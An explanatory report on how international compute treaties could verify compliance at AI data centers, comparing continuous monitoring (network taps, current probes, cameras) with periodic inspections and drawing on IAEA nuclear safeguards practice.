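# Continuous Monitoring and Periodic Inspection of Data Centers under Compute Treaties

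## What would a compute treaty check, and in what two ways?

A compute treaty is an international agreement that limits how states and companies use AI chips, or requires them to disclose that use. ("Compute" means computing power.) No such treaty is in force, but researchers have drafted several. All the drafts face the same practical problem: a government that gives up large AI projects will want proof that its rivals have given them up too. Much of that proof would have to come from data centers, the buildings that house AI chips by the thousand. An inspectorate can check a data center in two ways: by observing it at all hours, through instruments or resident inspectors, or by sending inspectors at intervals. Both methods have been used in arms control for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, uses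 surveillance cameras, and American and Soviet teams made short visits to each other's missile bases.

### Chips, training and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor that specializes in the arithmetic behind neural networks, mainly the multiplication of large grids of numbers. Companies use these chips for training and inference. Training creates a model by feeding it examples and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. Inference runs a finished model whose parameters no longer change, as when a chatbot answers a question. The same chips can do either, which complicates a treaty meant to stop the training of more powerful models while letting people keep using existing ones. An inspector who sees that chips are busy can't tell from that alone whether they are doing training or inference.

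The usual measure of a training run's size is its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, such as an addition or a multiplication. The total for a run is a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second that each chip sustains × seconds

A thousand chips running for one day can do the same total computation as one such chip running for a thousand days. Because chips differ in speed, treaty drafts convert them to H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, and a chip twice as fast counts as two H100s. In practice, chips run below their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data.

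Chips are a better target for inspection than code or ideas because they are physical and expensive, a leading model takes thousands of them, and very few firms can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that only three firms supply the fast memory AI chips need, and that the Dutch company ASML alone builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Training also concentrates chips in one place, because they must constantly exchange updates to the model. Developers therefore wire them tightly into clusters, and a big cluster needs a big building with a lot of power and cooling.

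Large training runs may be becoming less dependent on large data centers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that distributed training, which splits one run among distant sites, could let several groups of around 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. They expect a state that wanted to cheat to try this, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centers as well as very large ones.

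### A draft treaty and its thresholds

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, wrote the full text of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty is meant to keep anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at every mental task until researchers know how to do it safely. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to lead the effort.

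The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a state must report its plans in advance, open the code and data to supervised review, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need neither a report nor approval. The draft limits further training of models that already exist when the treaty starts to 10^23 FLOP, because many of those models took more than 10^24 FLOP to create and anyone can download them.

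These ceilings are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Scher and colleagues set the ceilings low to leave a margin for progress in algorithms. They cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall about threefold each year, so a fixed ceiling permits a stronger model every year. They would also restrict some AI research for the same reason. They would rather limit models by their abilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, whereas inspectors can at least try to count operations.

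A limit on training would do little if states could leave large clusters unmonitored, so the draft bans clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The rule applies to each cluster and sets no national total. Two universities in the same town may each keep 16 H100s, provided that nobody networks the two sets, pools them in one building or moves them between sites to avoid monitoring. Three standard servers in one building, with eight H100s each, would exceed the 16-chip limit.

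The 16-chip limit follows from the FLOP thresholds. On optimistic assumptions about speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so a violator who stayed under the limit would take a long time to train a banned model. The limit also wouldn't affect ordinary people, since 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses, and negotiators could well choose others.

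Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each state must register every cluster it has above the limit. The register lists each cluster's location, chip type, quantity and network links, with serial numbers where the state has them, and the state must update it at least every 90 days. A data center that a state has registered is a declared site, and any other is an undeclared site.

Governments are far from signing a compute treaty. Scher and colleagues themselves wrote in 2025 that the political will did not exist, and official statements up to early December 2026 support that view. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to open a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in November as a direct line for alerts about serious incidents. But Trump had said in September that he was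 reluctant to add new guardrails, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for lasting human control. Bessent said both sides want a human involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these announcements caps chips or training runs, or opens a data center to foreign inspectors.

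### What a violator could do

The reference site is a hypothetical declared data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents, each sustaining 4×10^14 FLOP per second, about 40 percent of an H100's peak. Together, the chips perform 4×10^19 FLOP per second and would reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours. Scher and colleagues judge a site of this size hard to hide because of its footprint and power draw, so the inspectorate can be expected to know where it is but would still need to determine what the chips are doing.

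Koopmanschap and Barten sort the ways to break a chip-based agreement by where the chips come from: chips already under monitoring, new chips that never reach a monitored site, and older chips that a state never declared. It is more useful for a data center inspectorate to start with what could go wrong at the site.

The operator could carry out a banned training run at a declared site, using chips that the inspectorate has already counted, without moving them or bringing anything unusual into or out of the building. Power readings alone might not expose the run. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify a chip's work from outside measurements when a well-resourced state is trying to disguise it, though easier if inspectors get temporary access to the code.

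The operator could also remove or add chips. Removed chips could be used at a site inspectors don't know about, and added chips would give a declared site unreported capacity. The draft requires 14 days' notice and prior approval for any planned transfer. It also counts broken chips as working until officials certify their destruction, since an operator could otherwise report working chips as broken and move them elsewhere.

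A false declaration misstates what a site contains or what it has done. Declarations about use are central to the method that Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator records every job, inspectors test the record until they trust it, and the operator then argues that too few chip-hours remain unexplained to hide a violation. (A chip-hour is one chip at work for one hour.) At a large site, even a small misstatement could hide a violation. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours at the reference site's speed, and the site supplies 2.4 million chip-hours every day. An operator who passed off 29 percent of one day's work as inference would hide the entire run.

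Cameras and visits at declared sites cannot directly reveal an undeclared site, so finding one depends on other sources, such as satellites and informants. Checks at declared sites can still provide evidence of one, because chips missing from them may be running elsewhere.

### Two families of methods

Continuous monitoring means observing a site at all hours with instruments, resident inspectors or both. Cameras can film the doors and racks, and meters can record power, heat and network traffic. Circuits on each chip, or on a second processor beside it, could report what the chip computes. Resident inspectors can work in shifts.

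Each of these yields a different kind of evidence. A camera can record a technician wheeling out a server, but not what the server calculated. By contrast, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes an instrument that fingerprints the traffic between a data center's clusters and the outside world. The fingerprints serve as raw evidence for later checks of the operator's claims. The proposal does not cover undeclared computing power.

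In periodic inspection, inspectors visit data centers at intervals, on a schedule, at random or at short notice. They can count chips, compare serial numbers with the register, read logs and question staff. A challenge inspection is a visit that a party or the inspectorate demands because it suspects a violation at a particular site.

Periodic inspection is closer to ready than continuous monitoring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic or surprise inspection as deployable now, with the strongest precedent of any method, but identifies labor as its weakness, because visits take many people and still leave the time between them uncovered. Continuous monitoring with cameras and resident inspectors also needs no new technology, but the methods that would show what the chips compute are immature. Scher and colleagues expect secure on-chip mechanisms to need another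 two to five years of development.

In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a December survey of the field, David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims any expertise, writes that if states agreed on a training pause now, they would probably have to switch off their data centers and verify the pause with inspectors and satellites. Better instruments would allow the chips to go back to permitted work.

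Most proposals combine continuous monitoring with periodic inspection. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections and five include tamper-proof cameras. The draft by Scher and colleagues has all three. The two approaches can also overlap. Scher and Thiergart describe visits in which inspectors count the chips and then install cameras to make sure the chips stay. Those cameras may record continuously, but if the footage is stored on site and nobody watches it until the next visit, inspectors won't learn from it that chips were removed until then.

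### Four measures of comparison

Coverage is the range of violations a method can reveal and the share of a site's chips and hours it applies to. Detection time runs from the start of a violation to its discovery. Cost includes the inspectorate's staff and equipment, as well as the work an operator loses when inspectors interrupt it or rules slow the chips down. Intrusiveness is how much a method reveals beyond whether the site complies. A data center may hold a company's unreleased models, users' private data or military work, so Scher and colleagues would let sensitive sites rely more on automated instruments and admit foreign inspectors to fewer areas.

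Improving on one measure tends to mean doing worse on another. If inspectors visit the reference site once a month and only count chips, they expose almost no secrets and barely disturb the operator. They will notice that a thousand chips are missing, unless the operator returns them before the visit, but they cannot detect a seven-hour training run that ended three weeks earlier, even with a complete count. A resident inspector with access to the code might recognize that run while it was under way, but would by then have read much of the company's most valuable software.

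## How fast must a violation be detected?

Three weeks is too late to stop a seven-hour training run, but it may be soon enough to prevent the harm that the resulting model could do. The deadline for inspectors is the critical time, the longest detection time that still lets other parties respond before the violation has achieved its aim:

critical time = time the violation needs to achieve its aim − time other parties need to respond

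*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, also requires that detecting a secret project and responding to it take less time in total than the cheating country needs to catch up with its rival. If catching up takes 12 months and a response takes three, inspectors have nine months to detect the project. If the violator needs only a week, inspectors can expose the violation, but probably not in time for anyone to prevent it.

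### How nuclear inspectors set their timetable

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) starts from the amount of material a bomb requires. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For uranium, the IAEA counts only the uranium-235 content, and the threshold is 25 kg in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235) and 75 kg in low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further.

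The agency then estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The estimates assume that the violator has already built its workshops, practiced on dummy parts and finished everything except the nuclear components. They leave out the time for transport to the workshop and final assembly. In the 2001 edition of the glossary, the IAEA wrote that detection time should roughly match conversion time, and it set target detection times that determined how often inspectors had to visit.

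| Starting material | Conversion time (2022 glossary) | Target detection time (2001 glossary) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either one in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

How often inspectors must check nuclear material depends heavily on its form. Plutonium in used fuel is mixed with intensely radioactive waste, and separating it takes time and special equipment, so inspectors can check it less often than plutonium metal.

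The one-month target is still in use. In July 2025 the IAEA (2025) cited it in a letter telling Iran that a check of its highly enriched uranium was overdue. But a target has little value without access. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that 17 months after the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had still not let inspectors into them, and Western governments were pressing it again to do so.

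Even with full access, detection within a month may be too slow. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, accepts the estimate that metal can be made into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, noting that Los Alamos took nine days or less to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb. He finds it puzzling that the IAEA allows itself a month to detect a diversion of such metal. He adds that even a month is far too short for diplomacy, since the agency's staff must first report to its board, and the board to the UN Security Council. On his reasoning, the critical time for metal is less than zero. Inspections can still deter a state that fears exposure, which is one of the agency's stated aims, but they can't be relied on to stop a state that goes ahead.

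A state can also divert a significant quantity in a single action (abrupt diversion) or, more slowly but less noticeably, in small amounts over an accounting period (protracted diversion). Frequent checks of the stock are meant to catch abrupt diversion. To catch protracted diversion, inspectors compare everything that entered and left a plant with what remains, but this comparison is never exact. Cochran estimates that at a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel, the unexplained difference is 0.5 to 1 percent of the plutonium passing through, which is enough for a large plant to lose a significant quantity every month without anyone noticing.

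### The same calculation for chips

For a compute treaty, the nearest equivalent of a significant quantity is the FLOP ceiling, and the equivalent of conversion time is the time that a given set of chips needs to reach it:

time to threshold = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second that each chip sustains)

A cluster of 1,000 chips, each performing 4×10^14 FLOP per second, performs 4×10^17 FLOP per second in total. It takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10^24 FLOP. The table applies the formula to clusters of other sizes, with the reference site in the last row.

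| H100-equivalents | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 2.9 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

These times depend on the assumed chip speed. Scher and colleagues get one week and two years for 16 chips because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 can sustain about two and a half times the speed used here. At their speed, the reference site would reach 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. Real runs could take longer, however, because the formula assumes that any number of chips can share a run without loss. Spreading a fairly small run over 100,000 chips would probably waste much of their time exchanging data, so an operator might prefer to use a tenth of the site for three days.

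An operator could go slower still by using 1 percent of the chips for 29 days, the counterpart of protracted diversion. The reference site can perform about 1.3×10^27 FLOP in a year, so a run of 10^24 is less than a tenth of 1 percent of its annual output. If the inspectorate's accounts had the 1 percent gap that Cochran describes for plutonium, a dozen banned runs a year could fit within that gap.

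### Which violations outrun a visiting schedule

An operator who knows the schedule can start a violation just after a visit, so the interval between visits is the detection time to plan for. Inspectors would have to visit more than three times a day to interrupt a seven-hour run reliably, so they would effectively have to be stationed at the site. Special trips wouldn't help much. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours of leaving an international airport. A team that left the airport as the run began could arrive five hours after it ended. The reference site could complete about 310 such runs in the 90 days that the draft allows between updates of the chip register.

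Visits are more likely to stop a run of 10^26 FLOP, which would occupy the whole reference site for 29 days. Inspectors who came every week would arrive before the run was a quarter finished and could stop it if they recognized what the chips were doing. By then, the run could have used 2.4×10^25 FLOP, 24 times the draft's ceiling of 10^24. Weekly visits can therefore enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP at this site but not one of 10^24. A run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 of the site's chips would also last through several weekly visits, but inspectors would have to spot it among 99,000 other chips doing permitted work.

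Chip theft falls in between. If an operator moved 1,000 chips to a hidden building that already had power, cooling and networking, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take 29 days. A monthly count might not reveal the loss until about the time the run finished, whereas a weekly count would leave at least three weeks to look for the chips. With 10,000 stolen chips, the run would take three days, and even a weekly count could be too late.

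A state without a hidden building would have to construct one first. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months, and that the fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt data center would take 12 months. Inspections every quarter, or even less often, could catch a project that slow if inspectors knew where to look.

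Of the two methods, only continuous monitoring could interrupt the fastest runs, and it would need to produce an alarm within hours. Whether it could do so depends on how long the sensors take to report and how long people take to read them.

A treaty could also slow the violator down. The draft lets the inspectorate restrict the connections between chips, since training needs much faster links than inference does. If the reference site were split into 100 groups of 1,000 chips, with links between groups too slow for training, each group would need at least 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, and weekly visits would become useful again. The restriction works somewhat like leaving plutonium in used fuel, though better methods of distributed training would weaken it. Scher and colleagues note that dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might put a violator a decade or more from its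 goal. They decided against this so that people could keep using existing AI.

### After the run ends

A finished training run breaks the treaty but may not cause harm immediately. The developer will usually want to train the model further for particular tasks, test what it can do and then deploy it, and heavy use also requires chips. Other parties may be able to respond during any of these steps. It is uncertain how long they would have, and a violator in a hurry could skip most of the testing.

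The deadline also depends on the size of the run. Scher and colleagues set their ceiling below the level at which they expect models trained with 2025 algorithms to be dangerous, and they estimate that gpt-oss-120B, a model anyone can download, took about 5×10^24 FLOP to train. The reference site could do that much training in 35 hours, but unless the state had better algorithms, it would only get a model comparable to one it could have downloaded for free. A state that wanted a decisive lead would probably need a much larger run, or many runs, which would give inspectors more time. Inspectors may therefore have weeks or months longer to prevent serious harm than the seven hours they have to prevent the smallest violation.

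Relying on that extra time would be risky because a trained model can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a state diverts 25 kg of uranium, inspectors who recover the metal can weigh it to confirm that they have it all. They can watch an operator delete a banned model, but they can't weigh or count anything to show that no other copy exists. Once a model has been released publicly, they would have no realistic chance of recovering every copy.

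Scher and colleagues therefore want training to stop before anyone creates a dangerous model. If a model existed that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, inspectors would have to control inference as well as training, which would be more intrusive. The critical time for such a model may end when the first copy leaves the site. An operator could make that copy within minutes of the end of the run, or save an unfinished version earlier.

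The nuclear analogy also fails because a banned training run removes nothing that inspectors could later find missing. A late plutonium inventory can still reveal an old diversion, unless the state has borrowed or faked a replacement, but a late visit to a data center can detect a past run only from records and other traces. The IAEA's practice of matching the time between inspections to the violator's timetable therefore carries over only if those traces last until the inspectors arrive.

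### Why the critical time shrinks

The plutonium needed for a bomb depends partly on the designer's skill, and Cochran argues that the official significant quantities are about eight times too high for that reason. But the agency has kept its planning figures the same for decades. A FLOP ceiling would go out of date much faster. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling threefold each year, it will fall 27-fold in three years. A model that would take the reference site 29 days to train today would then take about 26 hours, and weekly visits that could have interrupted the longer run would miss it. A two-year run on 16 unmonitored H100s would shrink to 27 days.

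Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation about sevenfold. Their draft lets the head of the inspectorate lower the thresholds immediately, for up to 30 days, if waiting would be dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that faster chips fit the same computation into a smaller facility, which is harder to find. In a building of fixed size, chips that are twice as fast also halve the time needed to reach any threshold.

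Gan calculates how this could affect a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop improving their models but keep installing chips, doubling their computing power every six months. The country behind needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats on the first day, 8.6 months if it waits a year, and 5.7 months if it waits two years. In this illustrative scenario, the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first after the pause ends, so the numbers matter only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. But the direction of the change doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If a response takes three months, the critical time falls from nine months at the start to less than three after two years, and quarterly inspections could then come too late.

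## What does round-the-clock monitoring see?

A sensor's reading is useful only once it reaches a person or program that can interpret it. In nuclear inspections, an instrument takes a reading, stores it, signs it and sends it to headquarters, where software or an inspector compares it with what the operator declared. A mismatch raises an alarm. Detection time includes all of these steps.

### How nuclear monitors report

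The IAEA uses the term "unattended monitoring system" for an instrument that works without an inspector present. Its *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes one for research reactors, which could produce material for a bomb if the operator ran them at higher power than declared. Sensors measure the temperature and flow of the cooling water, and a computer uses these measurements to calculate how much energy the reactor has produced. The IAEA compares the result with the declared power level.

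The computer sits in a cabinet that shows any tampering, with backup power for short outages. Where the state has agreed to remote transmission, the system also sends its data to the IAEA with a digital signature, a code computed from the data with a secret key. The IAEA can use the signature to confirm which instrument produced a reading and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the sensor was on the right pipe.

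Without a data link, the readings stay in the cabinet until an inspector collects them. In 2011 a system typically ran for about 90 days between visits, so the IAEA tested each new one for at least 90 days before installing it. With visits that far apart, inspectors learn of a violation no sooner than they would from quarterly inspections.

The IAEA began routine remote monitoring in 1997 and had connected 233 systems by 2010. Smartt writes in *Remote Monitoring Systems/Remote Data Transmission for International Nuclear Safeguards* that the practice grew rapidly because it reduced inspection effort and cost.

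The same links carry state-of-health data, which show whether an instrument is working properly or someone may have tampered with it. They let technicians tell an instrument that has detected nothing from one that has broken. In 2011 the IAEA collected these data every night. That would be slow for a data center, since the reference site could complete three seven-hour runs between nightly reports. Some instruments also send alarms. A monitor at certain uranium enrichment plants sends one when it can't confirm that the uranium is low-enriched, or when it develops a fault.

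The IAEA keeps a backup recording inside the instrument even when the link is working, so inspectors can later recover any readings lost when the connection fails or is cut. For a seven-hour training run, the recovered readings would probably arrive too late to stop it but could still show that it had happened.

In its 2025 safeguards report, the IAEA put the availability of its cameras, radiation monitors and electronic seals above 99.9 percent, which it credited to duplicate components and preventive maintenance. This equipment has helped the agency keep track of nuclear material in Ukraine, where inspectors have had trouble reaching some sites. But 99.9 percent availability still allows almost nine hours of downtime a year, long enough for one seven-hour run.

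People still do much of the comparison with declarations. The IAEA Bulletin (2016) explains that software picks out the camera images that contain movement, and inspectors then judge whether the activity fits the site's normal and reported operations. The IAEA is automating more of this work. Its Near Real Time System matches events that the operator declares with events that the instruments record, and signals to the operator when it is safe to take a step that is hard to undo, such as welding shut a canister of used fuel. By 2025 the IAEA had a first prototype, for a site in Finland that will bury such canisters.

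### A design for existing data centers

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a system that an inspectorate could add to chips already in use. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the design a working draft. "Low-trust" means that neither side has to rely on a complex chip that the other side could have tampered with.

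The system divides the chips into groups of perhaps a few hundred and records all network traffic between each group and the outside. This traffic must travel through monitored cables. On each cable, a glass splitter copies the light signal to a device called a network tap. During inference, the copied traffic includes users' prompts, the model's answers, file transfers, and the operator's commands.

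The tap computes a hash of each batch of traffic without interpreting it. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal the data. The hashes leave the site, while the operator keeps the traffic and can list what each stretch of it represents. The operator also recomputes the hashes to check that the tap isn't sending secrets to the inspectorate.

Later, the inspectorate picks some hashes at random, and the operator must feed the matching data into at least three isolated computers inside the site, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectorate and one by a third party. The computers rerun the job, check that it gives the recorded output and then check whether the treaty allows the job. They release a short verdict only if they agree. An operator who can't produce data to match a hash fails the test. If a rerun gives a different output, the declaration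 may be false or the equipment faulty, so the inspectorate investigates.

The inspectorate can check a small sample because a large violation would leave many false records. If a share *f* of the records is false and the inspectorate checks *n* of them at random, then:

chance of picking at least one false record = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If each record covers the same amount of computing, an operator who disguised a seven-hour run at the reference site as inference would have to falsify 29 percent of that day's records. Ten checks would have a 97 percent chance of picking at least one false record. If the operator instead spread the same run over 29 days using 1 percent of the chips, the inspectorate would need about 300 checks for a 95 percent chance. In either case, the rerun would still have to show that the record was false.

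The taps run at all hours, but the checks can happen at any later time. How quickly the inspectorate detects a violation therefore depends on how often it asks for samples and how fast the isolated computers can rerun them. One advantage of delay is that the inspectorate can search old records with newer software, and a violator can't predict what that software will find.

The design suits inference better than training. A few hundred chips can answer prompts by themselves, but a large training run connects many such groups, so the monitored boundary might have to enclose a whole cluster. The alternative is to tap the much faster links between chips, but engineers are still studying whether they can do that at scale. Taps at the boundary also don't record the calculations inside it, so Cankaya would compare the recorded work with what the hardware could have done in the same time.

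An optional memory test could provide more evidence. The inspectorate would fill a group's memory with random numbers and demand some of them back within a strict time limit. If the answers were correct and on time, the memory would have no room for a hidden model. Filling a whole group's working memory would take tens of minutes, during which the chips could do nothing else.

The taps are useful only if data can't bypass them. Cankaya assumes that guards, cameras or sensors cover the perimeter and the tap cables at all hours and record who enters and which machines they touch. Other sensors would check for radio or sound signals that could carry data out of the servers. Inspectors would also examine randomly chosen optical parts, sensors and seals, and check who made each device. The inspectorate would therefore need both periodic inspection and continuous monitoring before it could rely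 on the taps. How to install the equipment securely remains an open question.

### Detecting training from electric current

A chip's electric current can give a faster signal than traffic records, because it follows different patterns when the chip trains a model, answers prompts or sits idle. In earlier experiments, researchers used labeled examples to teach software to distinguish training from other work. Gargiulo and Kulp, in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), measured the current of a GPU, the most common type of AI chip, and identified its work with 97 percent accuracy on unfamiliar model families. Rahman and Tajdari, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), reached 98 percent accuracy with readings from the chips' own sensors.

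Both teams found that training was harder to detect under some disguises that were not in the examples. In the worst cases, Rahman and Tajdari's software detected 43 percent of the training and Gargiulo and Kulp's detected 48 percent. Gargiulo and Kulp restored detection to at least 98 percent with a second test.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, fitted a statistical model only to permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar without Kimpson having to anticipate every way of disguising forbidden work. The permitted work was idling and the two stages of inference (reading a prompt and generating an answer). Kimpson clamped a probe around a power cable of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip ran a small language model with 168 million parameters.

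Software divided the recordings into five-second windows and scored how far the current's pattern in each window differed from its pattern during permitted work. Kimpson used separate recordings of permitted work to set the threshold for a suspicious score. In the monitoring test, a new window began every second, and three suspicious windows out of five consecutive ones triggered an alarm.

On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, within declared inference. The recording cut four of them short, and the monitor detected the other 188. An alarm was already active when 47 of those began. For the rest, the median delay was 3.0 seconds. Across all five disguises Kimpson tried, the model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained training. If a monitor could match that delay at the reference site, the chips would complete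 about a ten-thousandth of a 10^24 FLOP run before the alarm.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm occurred. The chip ran inference for only 28 minutes, with no false alarms. Kimpson calculates that this could have happened even if the true rate during inference were about six false alarms an hour. The number of false alarms at a busy site with 100,000 chips is therefore unknown.

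The result depends on the reference recording, the sample of permitted work that Kimpson used to fit the model and set the threshold. When the reference left out idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of idle time, which inspectors would quickly notice. A corrupt reference is more dangerous. If the operator trains a model while inspectors are recording supposedly permitted work, the monitor can later miss hidden training without raising any false alarms. State-of-health data would not expose this, because the probe and computer would be working normally. Honest mistakes can also cause silent failure. When Kimpson used idling to set the threshold but left it out of the data used to fit the model, the monitor missed all 188 episodes.

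Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the reference recording and later test the monitor by running known training on the chip. A monitor may pass this test by flagging undisguised training and still miss training that looks more like permitted work. Inspectors should also record over several sessions, because in one check a monitor using a short reference from a single day flagged 29 percent of ordinary inference on other days. Every new kind of permitted work needs a recording too, so inspectors might have to return often to a commercial site that keeps changing its models.

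Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts a disguise to defeat the monitor, or the type of disguise that had worked best in the earlier studies. Attaching a probe to every chip at a large site would also be a major project. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham studied a simpler arrangement, in which a meter outside the chips measures a data center's power. In simulations of long training runs disguised as inference, their test caught most within a day. That would be soon enough to interrupt a 29-day run but not a seven-hour one.

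### What engineers have built so far

Several parts of a monitoring system for data centers already exist, but nobody has assembled them and tested the whole against a determined violator.

| Component | Status |
|---|---|
| Unattended sensors with signed remote transmission | In routine use at nuclear sites |
| Automatic matching of sensor data with declarations before an irreversible step | First IAEA prototype |
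| Current probe that detects undeclared work | Laboratory test on one chip (Kimpson) |
| Power meter that detects training across a data center | Simulation |
| Equipment that copies and stores network traffic | Commercial product; the Frankfurt stock exchange has used 60 devices |
| Fast hashing of traffic in simple hardware | Research designs; Cankaya knows of no product |
| Filter that removes hidden messages from traffic | Prototype on a programmable switch; no version with fixed circuits |
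| Exact rerun of an inference job | Proof of concept on a small model |
| Test for hidden data in memory | Early experiments |
| Cankaya's complete system | On paper |

### The limits of coverage

Instruments provide evidence only about the equipment they are attached to. If the inspectorate fits probes to 99,000 chips at the reference site, it learns nothing from them about the other 1,000. Similarly, at one type of nuclear reactor, the IAEA counts used fuel as it leaves by the normal route and installs a separate monitor to detect any that leaves through other openings. A data center inspectorate would need to find every chip and every cable out of the building before it could know that its instruments covered them all.

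An incorrectly installed probe can send authentic but misleading data. If it is attached to the wrong power cable, it could send correctly signed readings for years without measuring the chip that inspectors meant to monitor. Someone has to check the connection at installation and after any repair that could have changed it.

An alarm in Kimpson's experiment meant only that the chip had done something unlike its declared work. Hidden training, undisguised training and computing unrelated to AI all received similar scores. The monitor even flagged a run that discarded every update and therefore trained nothing. Under IAEA practice, such an alarm would count as an anomaly, which calls for an investigation but does not prove a violation.

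Detecting training would not be enough to show a violation, because the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues permits some training. Inspectors would also need to know a run's total FLOP and whether they had approved it, and a probe on one chip can't supply either fact. If a site had permission for some training, the reference recording would have to include it, and the monitor would then need to distinguish approved from unapproved training. Kimpson did not test this. Two runs could produce almost the same current while training very different models, and inspectors would need the code, the logs or a rerun of the job to tell them apart.

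## What can a visiting inspector find, and for how long?

On a visit, inspectors can examine the chips, the operator's records and the staff's account of what they did. Inspectors can learn what happened since the last visit only from evidence that remains when they arrive.

### Notice and surprise

The types of visit differ mainly in how much warning the operator gets. In a routine inspection, IAEA inspectors check that a plant's reports match its records and that its nuclear material is where the operator declared it. Under the standard agreement, the agency gives at least 24 hours' notice if the plant handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week's notice otherwise. It gives less warning of a short-notice inspection and none of an unannounced one. It chooses the date of a random inspection by chance. The agency can combine these features, as in short-notice random inspections.

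Unannounced inspections alone aren't enough at a plant where material keeps moving, because inspectors can't check items that have already left. The IAEA addresses this with a "mailbox", a secure computer in which the operator files a declaration every day, before knowing whether inspectors will come. The operator also agrees to keep each declared item at the plant for a set time. Inspectors who arrive at random can then compare a sample of the items with declarations that the operator can no longer change. If the sample matches, they can draw conclusions about all the items, including those that passed through while they were away.

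*Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* describes a six-month trial in 1993 at a Westinghouse reactor-fuel plant in the United States. Staff filed daily declarations about incoming uranium cylinders and finished fuel assemblies, and IAEA inspectors arrived unannounced eight times to check the declarations.

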